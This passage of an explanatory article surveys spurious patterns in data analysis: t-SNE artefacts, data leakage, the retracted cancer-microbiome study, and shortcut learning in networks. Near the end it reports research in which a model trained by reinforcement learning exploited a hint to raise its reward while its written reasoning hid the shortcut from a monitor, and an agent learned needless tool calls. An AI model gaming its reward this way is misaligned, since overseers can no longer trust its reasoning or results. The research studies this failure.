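Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that a t-SNE map can't show how strong the clusters are. For any clustered dataset, they can construct an "impostor" whose silhouette is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's, but which has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. When they built an impostor for measurements of 2,638 cells, its map was practically indistinguishable from the original's. They also prove that any two maps t-SNE can produce,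 however different, can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. When they changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most 1%, they obtained strikingly different maps.

t-SNE also represents outliers poorly. Bergam and colleagues prove that no t-SNE map can show one point extremely far from all the others. In a sample of financial records in which 1% were fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart.

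Some of these examples are artificial, and t-SNE's insensitivity to C can be an advantage. Five thousand irrelevant variables, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, would add about 100 to every squared distance, give or take 2. They would lower the silhouette in the example from 0.67 to about 0.04, although the groups would still be real. This noise would largely leave the t-SNE map unchanged. Data with many variables can therefore contain real groups even when the silhouette is low, though a clear map doesn't prove that the groups exist.

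Bergam and colleagues recount earlier researchers' proof that t-SNE will show clusters in the data if they are roughly spherical and sufficiently well separated. The converse does not hold, so clusters on the map need not be well separated in the data. Real clusters often don't meet the proof's conditions, and then t-SNE can miss them. Even a single added point can hide clear clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups. When they added one point at the overall average, the groups disappeared from the map. With so many dimensions, the average is closer to most points than any other point is, so the added point becomes their nearest neighbour and pulls them together.

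UMAP works similarly. It builds a network of neighbouring points, then arranges the points as if linked ones attracted each other and unlinked ones repelled each other. In Bergam and colleagues' experiments, UMAP also drew similar clusters for the real cells and the impostor, though in different positions. It was just as unstable when all distances were nearly equal, but adding a single point disrupted its plots less.

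These faults have caused a dispute in genomics, where many papers include maps of cells. In 2023, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued that t-SNE and UMAP distort single-cell data so badly that they are unreliable even for exploration. Defenders reply that the maps preserve clusters well enough for exploration. The critics are right that distances and gaps on a map are poor evidence, but maps can still help researchers find groups worth testing. The tests should use the original measurements, because clustering the positions on the map would treat its exaggerated gaps as data.

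When an expected cluster is missing, the map alone can't show whether the cause is the data, the settings or the drawing. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, suggest examining the affinities or the network before the algorithm draws the map. If points with the same known label are not linked there, no drawing can be expected to bring them together. If they are linked but end up apart on the map, the problem is in the drawing.

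Null data can also be used to test maps. An analyst can simulate 19 datasets from a single normal distribution with the same covariances as the real data, map them with the same settings used for the real map, and shuffle the real map among them. A colleague who has never seen the real map then tries to pick it out. If it looks no different from the simulated maps, the colleague has a 1 in 20 chance of guessing correctly.

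## Ruling out patterns created by collecting and processing the data

A pattern that is too strong to be luck may still come from the way researchers collected and processed the data. Suppose a laboratory compares blood from 100 people with a disease and 100 healthy people. The patients' samples have been in a freezer for two years, while the healthy people's samples arrived last week. A protein that breaks down in storage will be lower in almost every patient. This difference is useless for diagnosis because storage caused it, yet shuffling the labels won't reproduce it, and it will appear in any random half of the samples. It will also appear in next year's samples if the laboratory stores them the same way.

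### Eight kinds of leakage

If a pattern like this links the inputs to the outcome, it inflates a model's test score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, call this leakage and distinguish eight types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score a model on the same examples that trained it |
| Processing training and test data together | They copy rare cases to balance the classes and only then split the data, so copies of one case end up on both sides |
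| Selecting features on all the data | They keep the 20 genes that best separate the patients, including the test patients |
| Duplicates | The same X-ray enters a pooled collection twice, through two public sources |
| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Temporal leakage | Researchers train a model on records from 2020 and test it on records from 2015 |
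| Dependence between training and test data | Tissue images from one patient are on both sides, although the claim is about new patients |
| Biased test sample | A test of an autism classifier leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

The last type goes beyond the usual meaning of leakage, because no information passes from the test data to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also relies on a spurious correlation and inflates scores.

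They counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one review of neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. The totals show that leakage is widespread, but not how common it is overall, because the list only includes reviews that found errors. The totals are also probably too low, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

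### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also looked closely at research on predicting civil war. Several political scientists had reported that complex models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, predict civil wars far better than logistic regression. Logistic regression is a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. A search produced 124 papers, of which 12 focused on predicting civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and these were the only ones that claimed complex models were better. All four had appeared in leading journals.

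The most instructive error was in how Muchlinski and colleagues handled missing values. They filled the gaps in their training and test data together, using estimates based on the other columns, including the one that recorded whether a war broke out. If countries at war tend to be poor, this procedure fills in a low income for a test country that had a war, and the model can then "predict" the war from that income. In an earlier draft, *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (2021), Kapoor and Narayanan report that over 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and that 70 of the 90 variables were missing for every test case. The model was therefore tested mostly on filled-in values.

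Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, repeated the error by reusing a dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in. Wang did so while trying to correct other mistakes in the original analysis. In the fourth paper, Kaufman and colleagues gave their models every variable in a dataset, including some that recorded civil wars as other researchers had counted them.

After correction, the complex models had no advantage over logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random case of war higher than a random case without war, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Leakage had raised logistic regression's scores too, but complex models fit spurious patterns more easily, so the errors also changed which method seemed best.

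None of the errors was apparent from the papers' text. Kapoor and Narayanan found them by reading the code. They mostly did not rerun analyses in which they saw nothing wrong, so there may be more than four.

### A microbial signature for every cancer

In March 2020, Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that nearly every kind of cancer has its own mixture of microbes. They used 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection of sequenced tumours, blood and normal tissue. Their models could distinguish 32 of 33 cancer types from all the others, mostly with 95% to 100% accuracy. For 20 types, they also found microbial signatures in patients' blood, which suggested a new kind of cancer test. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, reports that the study was key to the founding of a start-up, Micronoma, and was cited 610 times.

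Some of the microbes were strange: the most important one for identifying a rare cancer of the adrenal gland was Hepandensovirus, which infects shrimp. This led Gihawi, Ge and colleagues to examine the data, though they did not regard it as a fatal flaw. They report two errors in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023).

The first problem was in how the microbial reads were counted. A sequencing machine produces millions of short stretches of DNA, called reads, and nearly all the reads from a tumour sample are human. Poore and colleagues discarded the reads that matched a human reference genome and compared the rest with a database of microbial genomes. This first step missed an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues checked. The database did not contain the human genome, and some of its unfinished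 bacterial genomes included pieces of human DNA labelled as bacterial. The leftover human reads matched these pieces and were counted as bacteria. In bladder cancer, the original study reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, while the reanalysis found 36.

This error explains why the samples seemed to contain so many bacteria, but not necessarily why each type of cancer seemed to have its own. The second error could produce that pattern even in samples with no microbes. It arose when Poore and colleagues normalised the counts to remove differences between laboratories before training their models. In the raw data, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples contained no reads of the shrimp virus, and the other contained two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of the adrenal cancer had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low.

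To find out how much such values could explain, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero. They ran the original study's code on the normalised values. The typical classifier correctly identified 94% of the tumours of its cancer type and rejected 90% of the others. Of the 32 classifiers, 14 did at least as well as those in the original study. Since the raw data were identical for every tumour, the classifiers' success can only have come from the normalisation.

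### How a label gets into the features

The simplest way to turn zeros into values that identify the label is to use the label when normalising. Suppose six tumour samples contain no reads of some microbe. A researcher adds 1 to each count to avoid zeros, then divides by the sample's total reads, because samples with more reads in total tend to have more reads of everything. The fourth column of the table shows the result. The last column shows the result of dividing instead by the average total for the tumour's cancer type, which is 4 million for type A and 3 million for type B.

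| Cancer type | Total reads (millions) | Reads of the microbe | Divided by the sample's own total | Divided by the average for its cancer type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A | 6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

No cut-off in the fourth column classifies more than four of the six tumours correctly. In the last column, a cut-off of 0.3 gets all six right, although the microbe is absent from every tumour. Holding out some tumours as test data would not expose the mistake, because the researcher used their labels to calculate their values too. A better check is whether the same step would work for a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown. Here it wouldn't, because the researcher would not know which average to use.

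Real methods are less crude, but they can have the same effect. *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (gtonkinhill, 2023) simulated 200 samples in four batches and gave each sample one of two made-up diseases that had no effect on its microbes. The normalisation method received each sample's batch and disease, so that it could remove the effect of the batch and preserve the effect of the disease. This worked well when the diseases were spread randomly over the batches. But when one disease was more common in some batches, normalisation made the samples cluster by disease.

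The cause of the error in the cancer study is less clear. Poore and colleagues used the same normalisation method but gave it the sample type, such as tumour or blood, rather than the cancer type. gtonkinhill added a correction on this point and conceded that using the sample type makes a false cancer signature less likely. Gihawi and colleagues say they don't know exactly where the error arose. The normalisation may have given zeros a different value for each laboratory or hospital. Many of these handled mainly certain cancers, so the value would then also indicate the cancer type.

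### The defence and the retraction

The original team, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, replied in February 2024 with *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They trained new classifiers on the raw counts from one sequencing centre at a time, and these did as well as classifiers trained on the normalised counts. They found human DNA in only about 1% of the genomes in their database, and removing every microbe with an affected genome made little difference to the classifiers. They also applied the critics' counting method to the whole collection and still found differences between cancers.

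These arguments are serious, but they leave other explanations open. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that even a small share of contaminated genomes can produce huge false counts. The contamination often consists of sequences that occur many times in the human genome, so a single misplaced piece can match many human reads. Working within one sequencing centre removes differences between centres, but gtonkinhill points out that samples sequenced at the same centre came from different hospitals and parts of the body.

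Sepich-Poore and colleagues also ran a control in which they shuffled the cancer labels, and their classifiers did much worse. This shows that the original labels were related to the data, but it can't show whether the relationship came from biology or an artefact, because shuffling breaks both kinds of link. The critics' test with empty data is more informative because it removes the biology and keeps the processing.

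*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch reprints, expert review had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions "are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. According to the review *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, they still make the broader claim that many cancers have a microbial signature.

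By then, more than a dozen other studies had used the same data. Hermida and colleagues used the normalised values to model patients' survival, and the journal has since retracted that paper too. Mao and colleagues' model of breast cancer survival included *Methanothermus*, a microbe that lives in hot vents on the sea floor. Anyone who read these papers as separate confirmations of the original finding would have counted one error many times, as with the civil-war papers that shared a filled-in dataset.

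### What later sequencing found

Ge and colleagues recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types. Where the two studies could be compared, half of the original counts were at least 56 times too high. They found no evidence of a community of microbes in any of the cancers. But they did find human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, at high levels in 50 of 64 cervical tumours, compared with one of 66 other samples from cervical cancer patients. This result serves as a positive control, showing that the stricter method had not thrown away everything.

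Later studies used tumours from a different source, a British project that has sequenced the genomes of thousands of cancer patients. In *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*, Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025) examined 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer and found that only colorectal tumours had unmistakably distinct microbes.

Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, analysed 16,369 tumour genomes from the same project. They tested their method on mixtures of human and microbial DNA in known proportions, and on control samples with no added DNA. Skin bacteria appeared even in these controls, so the bacteria must have come from the laboratory. Most cancer types at first seemed to contain microbes. The researchers then removed the species that were about equally common in all cancers, which are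 likely to be contaminants. After that, only cancers of the mouth and throat, oesophagus, stomach, and colon and rectum consistently showed a signal above the background. Microbes normally live in all these parts of the body. The filter would also remove a microbe that really did live in every kind of tumour.

Some evidence still favours the original team. Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, compared the cleaned datasets that the two sides now use. For 19 or 20 of 24 cancer types, depending on the direction of the comparison, the microbes in one dataset were more similar to those of the same cancer in the other dataset than to those of other cancers. They conclude that the signatures are biological rather than artefacts of processing. The agreement makes an error in either side's software less likely, but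 both datasets come from the same sequenced samples, so bacteria that entered the samples in a hospital or laboratory would appear in both. Such contamination can also look specific to a cancer, since Dohlman, Arguijo Mendoza and colleagues found that each sequencing centre in the American collection had its own characteristic contaminants. Both datasets detected papillomavirus well in head and neck cancers, but neither reliably detected *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer or hepatitis B in liver cancer.

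The British results make it unlikely that nearly every cancer has its own community of microbes. They don't rule out a few microbes in some tumours outside the digestive tract, where any real signal is close to the level of contamination.

### Beer, beans and race

Images can also carry traces of how they were made. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately trained a neural network on two tasks that should be impossible. The network predicted from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer and whether they avoided refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease. The network's AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

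These scores are modest but clearly better than guessing, even though eating beans is not thought to change how a knee looks on an X-ray. The researchers traced the predictions to other information in the images, including differences between clinics and between X-ray machines. For example, suppose 60% of the patients at one clinic avoid beans, compared with 30% at another of the same size. A model that recognises only which clinic an image came from would then have an AUC of 0.65.

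Such cues are hard to remove. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* reports that the team had little success, because a network that could no longer use one cue would use another it hadn't used before. Networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

Researchers should not dismiss a prediction just because it makes no medical sense. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports an equally surprising result that survived much harder tests. The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists have no known way of seeing in an X-ray. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms, and performance stayed high on images from outside the training data.

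The researchers also tested several possible explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while the patients' diseases and breast density each predicted it with an AUC of 0.61. No single part of the body accounted for the result, and it persisted when the researchers filtered out either the fine detail or the broad shapes in the images.

The networks can therefore predict race from these images, but it is unclear how. Tests at other hospitals rule out cues peculiar to one hospital, but not differences that exist at most hospitals, for example in the equipment that serves different groups of patients. The result also doesn't hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Their predictions of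 race were less accurate and did not generalize well. The experiments suggested that the networks were picking up known confounders.

### Checks to run

**Data should be split by person and site before any processing.** If each patient has two images and a random 20% of the images become test data, about 80% of the test images will have the same patient's other image in the training data. Grouping the split by patient prevents this, and grouping it by site also guards against cues from clinics and machines. The analyst should fill gaps, rescale values, select features and correct for batch effects only after splitting. The settings for each step should come from the training data and be applied unchanged to the test data.

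Kapoor and Narayanan provide a 21-question form for researchers to justify each of these decisions. They report that it would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers, although readers can only verify the answers if the code and data are public. Splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't protect against errors made before the split. For example, human DNA in a bacterial database affects both sets.

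The analyst can try to **predict the site from the input** by training the same kind of model to identify the hospital, machine or year instead of the outcome. This often works. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* cites early studies in which networks could tell which hospital a chest X-ray came from. A predictable site is a problem only if the outcome also differs between sites, so the analyst should next predict the outcome from the site, machine and date alone. If that simple model does nearly as well as the full one, there is little evidence that the full model has found anything in the patients. Comparing patients within a single site is a further check, and testing at new sites is a stronger one.

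A **negative control** is an outcome that should be impossible to predict from the inputs. A model is trained to predict it using the same inputs, split and code as for the real outcome. The resulting AUC is often a fairer baseline than the 0.5 expected by chance. If a network can predict beer drinking from knee X-rays with an AUC of 0.73, then an AUC of 0.73 for a subtle disease in the same X-rays is weak evidence that the disease is visible in the knee. The control outcome should vary between sites about as much as the real one, or the test may miss cues that differ between sites. A high score is a reason to look for the cue, but it doesn't prove there is an artefact, because people can be wrong about what is impossible to predict, as they were about predicting race from X-rays. Beer drinking may also be partly predictable because men drink more beer and tend to have larger knees.

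**The analyst can empty the input features** while keeping the labels and all the processing. For microbes, that means using only those with no reads. For X-rays, it can mean covering the organ being studied or using only file properties. In one pool of X-rays, file properties alone were enough to "detect" pneumonia in children. With the content removed, performance should fall to chance, and anything above that comes from the processing or from whatever remains in the input.

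A model that passes may still rely on a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* describes networks tested on medical images with different parts covered. The scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays and none for glaucoma, an eye disease. But the study warns that a network can focus on the correct part of the eye and still use the wrong feature.

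## Why training favours shortcuts

As with the knee X-rays, a network that can no longer use one artefact may learn another instead of the rule its developers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Unlike an overfitted rule, a shortcut still works on new examples from the same source.

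In their example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. Both rules fit the training pictures equally well, so the network's inductive bias determined which one it learned. A convolutional network, which processes every part of a picture in the same way, could not have used this shortcut.

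It is harder to explain why a network would take a shortcut when the true rule predicts the training labels better.

### How predictive a feature is, and how easy it is to extract

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers generated data from two hidden features, a core feature and a shortcut, and varied both properties. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut was less predictive but had a stronger signal in the input. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier might use the shortcut a little, so the researchers measured how much more a network relied on it than the ideal classifier did.

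Networks relied mainly on the less predictive feature when the signal was strong enough, and deeper networks relied on it more. Linear models had little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

The same thing happened with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each shape's colour helped predict the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a standard image network relied too much on the circle's colour, although the square's colour was more predictive. This may be why networks readily learn backgrounds, since the grass usually fills more of a photograph than the cow.

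*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available to a network as it correlates more strongly with the label.

### A light with two switches

A staircase light has one switch at the top and one at the bottom, and it is on whenever exactly one of them is up, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither switch alone helps predict the light, because the light is on half the time whichever way that switch points. Suppose a third input, whether it is dark outside, matches the light 90% of the time. A model can then use darkness as a shortcut instead of learning the perfect rule, which requires both switches.

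Let +1 stand for "on", "up" and "dark", and −1 for their opposites. An untrained network gives each answer a probability of about one half, so its loss is about 0.69 per example. The first training step changes the weight on each input roughly in proportion to the average product of that input and the label. This average is 0 for each switch and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for darkness, so the weight on darkness grows and the loss falls from the first step. To use the switches, the network needs neurons that combine them, such as one that responds when the top switch is up and the bottom one is down. With small random starting weights, the neurons respond only weakly to such combinations, so the network takes longer to learn them.

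A network that uses darkness alone does best by giving its answer a probability of 90%, which lowers the loss to 0.33. By then most examples have little left to teach. Each example affects the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. For 100 examples, the push towards the XOR rule is:

| Stage | 90 examples that match the shortcut | 10 exceptions | Total |
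|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 90 × 0.5 = 45 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 50 |
| Shortcut learned | 90 × 0.1 = 9 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 18 |

The XOR rule would get all 100 examples right, but the push towards it has fallen by almost two thirds. If darkness matched the light 99% of the time, the push would fall from 50 to 2.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with a network of 500 hidden units that separated two classes of points on a plane. The network used both coordinates, but when the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, it used only the horizontal coordinate.

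### A theorem about the XOR case

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that training can decisively favour a shortcut over the true rule. Each example in their data has d inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of two inputs. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label except in a share λ of cases, and the rest are noise. A two-layer network learns from fresh examples at every step by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. The proof requires small starting weights, a small learning rate, a wide enough network and large batches. It also requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so exceptions to the shortcut must become rarer as the number of inputs grows.

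Learning then goes through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the sign that makes the neuron's output agree with the shortcut.
2. These weights then grow exponentially. The XOR feature grows too, but from a much smaller start, and by the end of this phase the network's answers depend entirely on the shortcut.
3. For the rest of training, the shortcut grows more slowly, because the network already gets most examples right by a wide margin. Those wide margins also suppress the XOR feature exponentially.

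As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even after enough training steps for the network to learn XOR when the shortcut is absent. Overfitting can't be the cause, since the network never trains on the same batch twice.

The condition on λ matters a great deal. If exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, the proof no longer applies, and in simulations with 100 inputs the network eventually learned XOR when exceptions were common enough. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified version with one neuron, in which the XOR feature grows at a rate proportional to

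2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

The first factor is 0.18 when λ is 10%, which is the 18 out of 100 in the table above. Growth is about 4 times slower than this if 1% of examples are exceptions and 29 times slower if 0.1% are. Developers may therefore stop training while the model still has a shortcut that more training would correct.

In the simulations where the network learned XOR, it also kept the shortcut, in a separate group of neurons. This supports repair methods that retrain only the last layer, because they depend on the network having learned both features and merely weighted them badly. Under the theorem's conditions, a new last layer would have almost no XOR feature to use. Other methods train a network briefly, treat its mistakes as likely exceptions, and give them more weight in a second round. The first round has to last until the network follows the shortcut, or its mistakes will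 not pick out the exceptions.

### Simple rules can also be the right ones

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple rules before complex ones. It is harmful only when the simple rule is wrong. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers to do arithmetic on a "clock" with 97 numbers, in chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. A model can compute the final answer from the written middle step, which takes one operation, or from the original problem, which takes two. To find out which it did, the researchers changed the middle step and checked whether the final answer changed.

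Models trained on chains with few errors used the middle step, as they should. When 10% of the middle steps in the training data were wrong but only 1% of the original problems were, a model first learned to use the middle step, then switched to the original problem with more training. It moved from the easy rule to the more accurate one, as the XOR networks did when exceptions were common enough.

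### Where in a network shortcuts arise

If shortcuts were confined to one layer, developers could repair only that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov looked for such a layer in four types of image network, each divided into six blocks (*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, 2025). They used three shortcuts: a digit in the corner of a photograph that revealed its class, a background that matched the type of bird, and a link between gender and hair colour. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on clean data, on data with the shortcut, or on both, with some blocks learning from one and the rest from the other.

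In one case, a ResNet-18 network trained on photographs containing a digit that nearly always matched the class misclassified 25.3% of clean test pictures, compared with 4.3% for the same network trained on clean pictures. No single block of the network accounted for all the extra errors. When only the last layer was trained on the pictures with the digit, it made almost no extra errors, because the earlier blocks had not learned to pass on the digit in a form it could use. Training only the last layer on clean pictures removed about three quarters of the extra errors.

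Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that earlier blocks encode the shortcut and later ones "forget" the true features. "Forget" is a little misleading for the last layer, since a clean last layer could recover most of the accuracy from what the earlier blocks still provided. When the shortcut was nearly perfect, a clean last layer removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors across the three shortcuts and four networks. This result is much more encouraging than the XOR theorem, perhaps because these networks had already learned useful features from ImageNet.

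The position of the shortcut within the network varied. Most of the networks encoded the digit mainly in the middle blocks, while about 60% of the encoding of gender was in the fifth of the six blocks. A repair aimed at particular layers would therefore have to be tailored to the dataset and the network.

### Shortcuts in language models

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it on many separate collections of examples, such as coding tasks or requests it should refuse. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also learn incidental features of these collections. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Something about the form of the question triggered a rebuttal, even though the model could add.

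The researchers built a program that searches for prompts that trigger such failures, and it returned 75 prompts for each model. Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user on 52% of its prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 23% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 9%. The program looks for the worst cases, so these figures don't measure how often the failures occur in ordinary use, and all three models now have successors. Most of the failures persisted when the researchers rephrased the prompts, so they didn't depend on the exact wording. The researchers also traced many failures in Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public, to specific patterns in that data.

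Models can also use grammar as a cue. Shaib (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that language models, including GPT-4o, associate certain sentence structures with certain topics, and that these associations can override a question's meaning.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can create shortcuts that are harder to notice. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics questions where the number printed beside each question was also its answer. The model learned to use this hint, and its reward rose above that of a model trained without it, but its performance collapsed when the researchers removed the hint. Its written reasoning looked plausible, so GPT-4o was poor at detecting the shortcut by reading it. The model's confidence in its answer was a better sign of the shortcut, because it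 was often high near the start of the reasoning.

### Agents that search for no reason

An agent can also learn a shortcut for choosing its next action, which may not affect its final answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and its reward depended only on the final answer. In each run, they added one cue to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems. They then tested the agent on new mathematics problems, each with and without the cue. The table shows how often it searched the web on two sets of problems, DeepMath and the easier GSM8K.

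| Cue during training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Label that looks like a web index entry | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

The index label raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39 percentage points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. Someone who checked only the answers would probably have missed the problem.

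The reverse design had little effect. The researchers added cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems and then tested the agent on factual questions. Python use rose by at most 5 points, about as much as in agents trained without any cue.

Yang and colleagues argue that an agent has to learn to use a tool well before it can associate a cue with that tool. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but hardly changed on the mathematics problems. The meaning of the cue also matters, because programming cues on the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The agent learned only one of the two tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of skill from the effects of other differences between searching and coding. The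 study also used only one model and trained it once per condition.

The effect depended heavily on the strength of the correlation. With the answer-tag cue, searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when the cue appeared only on factual questions, by 11.7 points when 80% of the questions with the cue were factual, and not at all when 70% were. Penalising each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary reduced needless searches to 0.3% or less without making the answers less accurate.

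### Whether larger models or more data solve the problem

A larger network can represent more complex rules, but that doesn't change which feature lowers the loss first. Adding more data from the same source doesn't change this either, because the shortcut still fails on the same share of examples. Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that even very large datasets contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

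Early experiments suggested that larger models could rely more on shortcuts. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that when training gave extra weight to groups where the shortcut fails, larger image models did worse on those groups. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reported that larger language models were more likely to exploit shortcuts in prompt examples. But *From What to How* (2025) found that larger versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, were better at rejecting misleading pictures.

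The broadest test so far supports both sides to some extent. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) compared 194 models of this kind, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, and also worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst. For this they used CelebA, which has one shortcut, from gender to hair colour, and UrbanCars, which has two, because both the background and a nearby object suggest the type of car. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 would mean that larger models always scored better.

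| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models in this collection often differ in other ways too, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. The larger ones scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst group in UrbanCars. But about half of the UrbanCars comparisons favoured the larger model, so size seems to have no reliable effect there.

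More data and better data both helped. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The two sets of models also differed in design, so Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing this gap to filtering alone. But when they compared models of the same design, filtered and larger datasets still tended to give better results.

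Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide when choosing between such models. Two of them scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, but 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst group in UrbanCars.

Training models on examples that break a shortcut may help more than making them larger. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best model often relied on these patterns. Further training on synthetic examples made models better at resisting spurious patterns they had not seen before, but it lowered their overall performance.

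## Testing a model where the shortcut fails, and retraining it

Suppose we test a bird classifier on 1,000 photographs. In 950 of them the bird is in its usual surroundings, with waterbirds over water and landbirds on land. A model that uses only the background gets these 950 right and the other 50 wrong, so it scores 95% overall and 0% on the exceptions.

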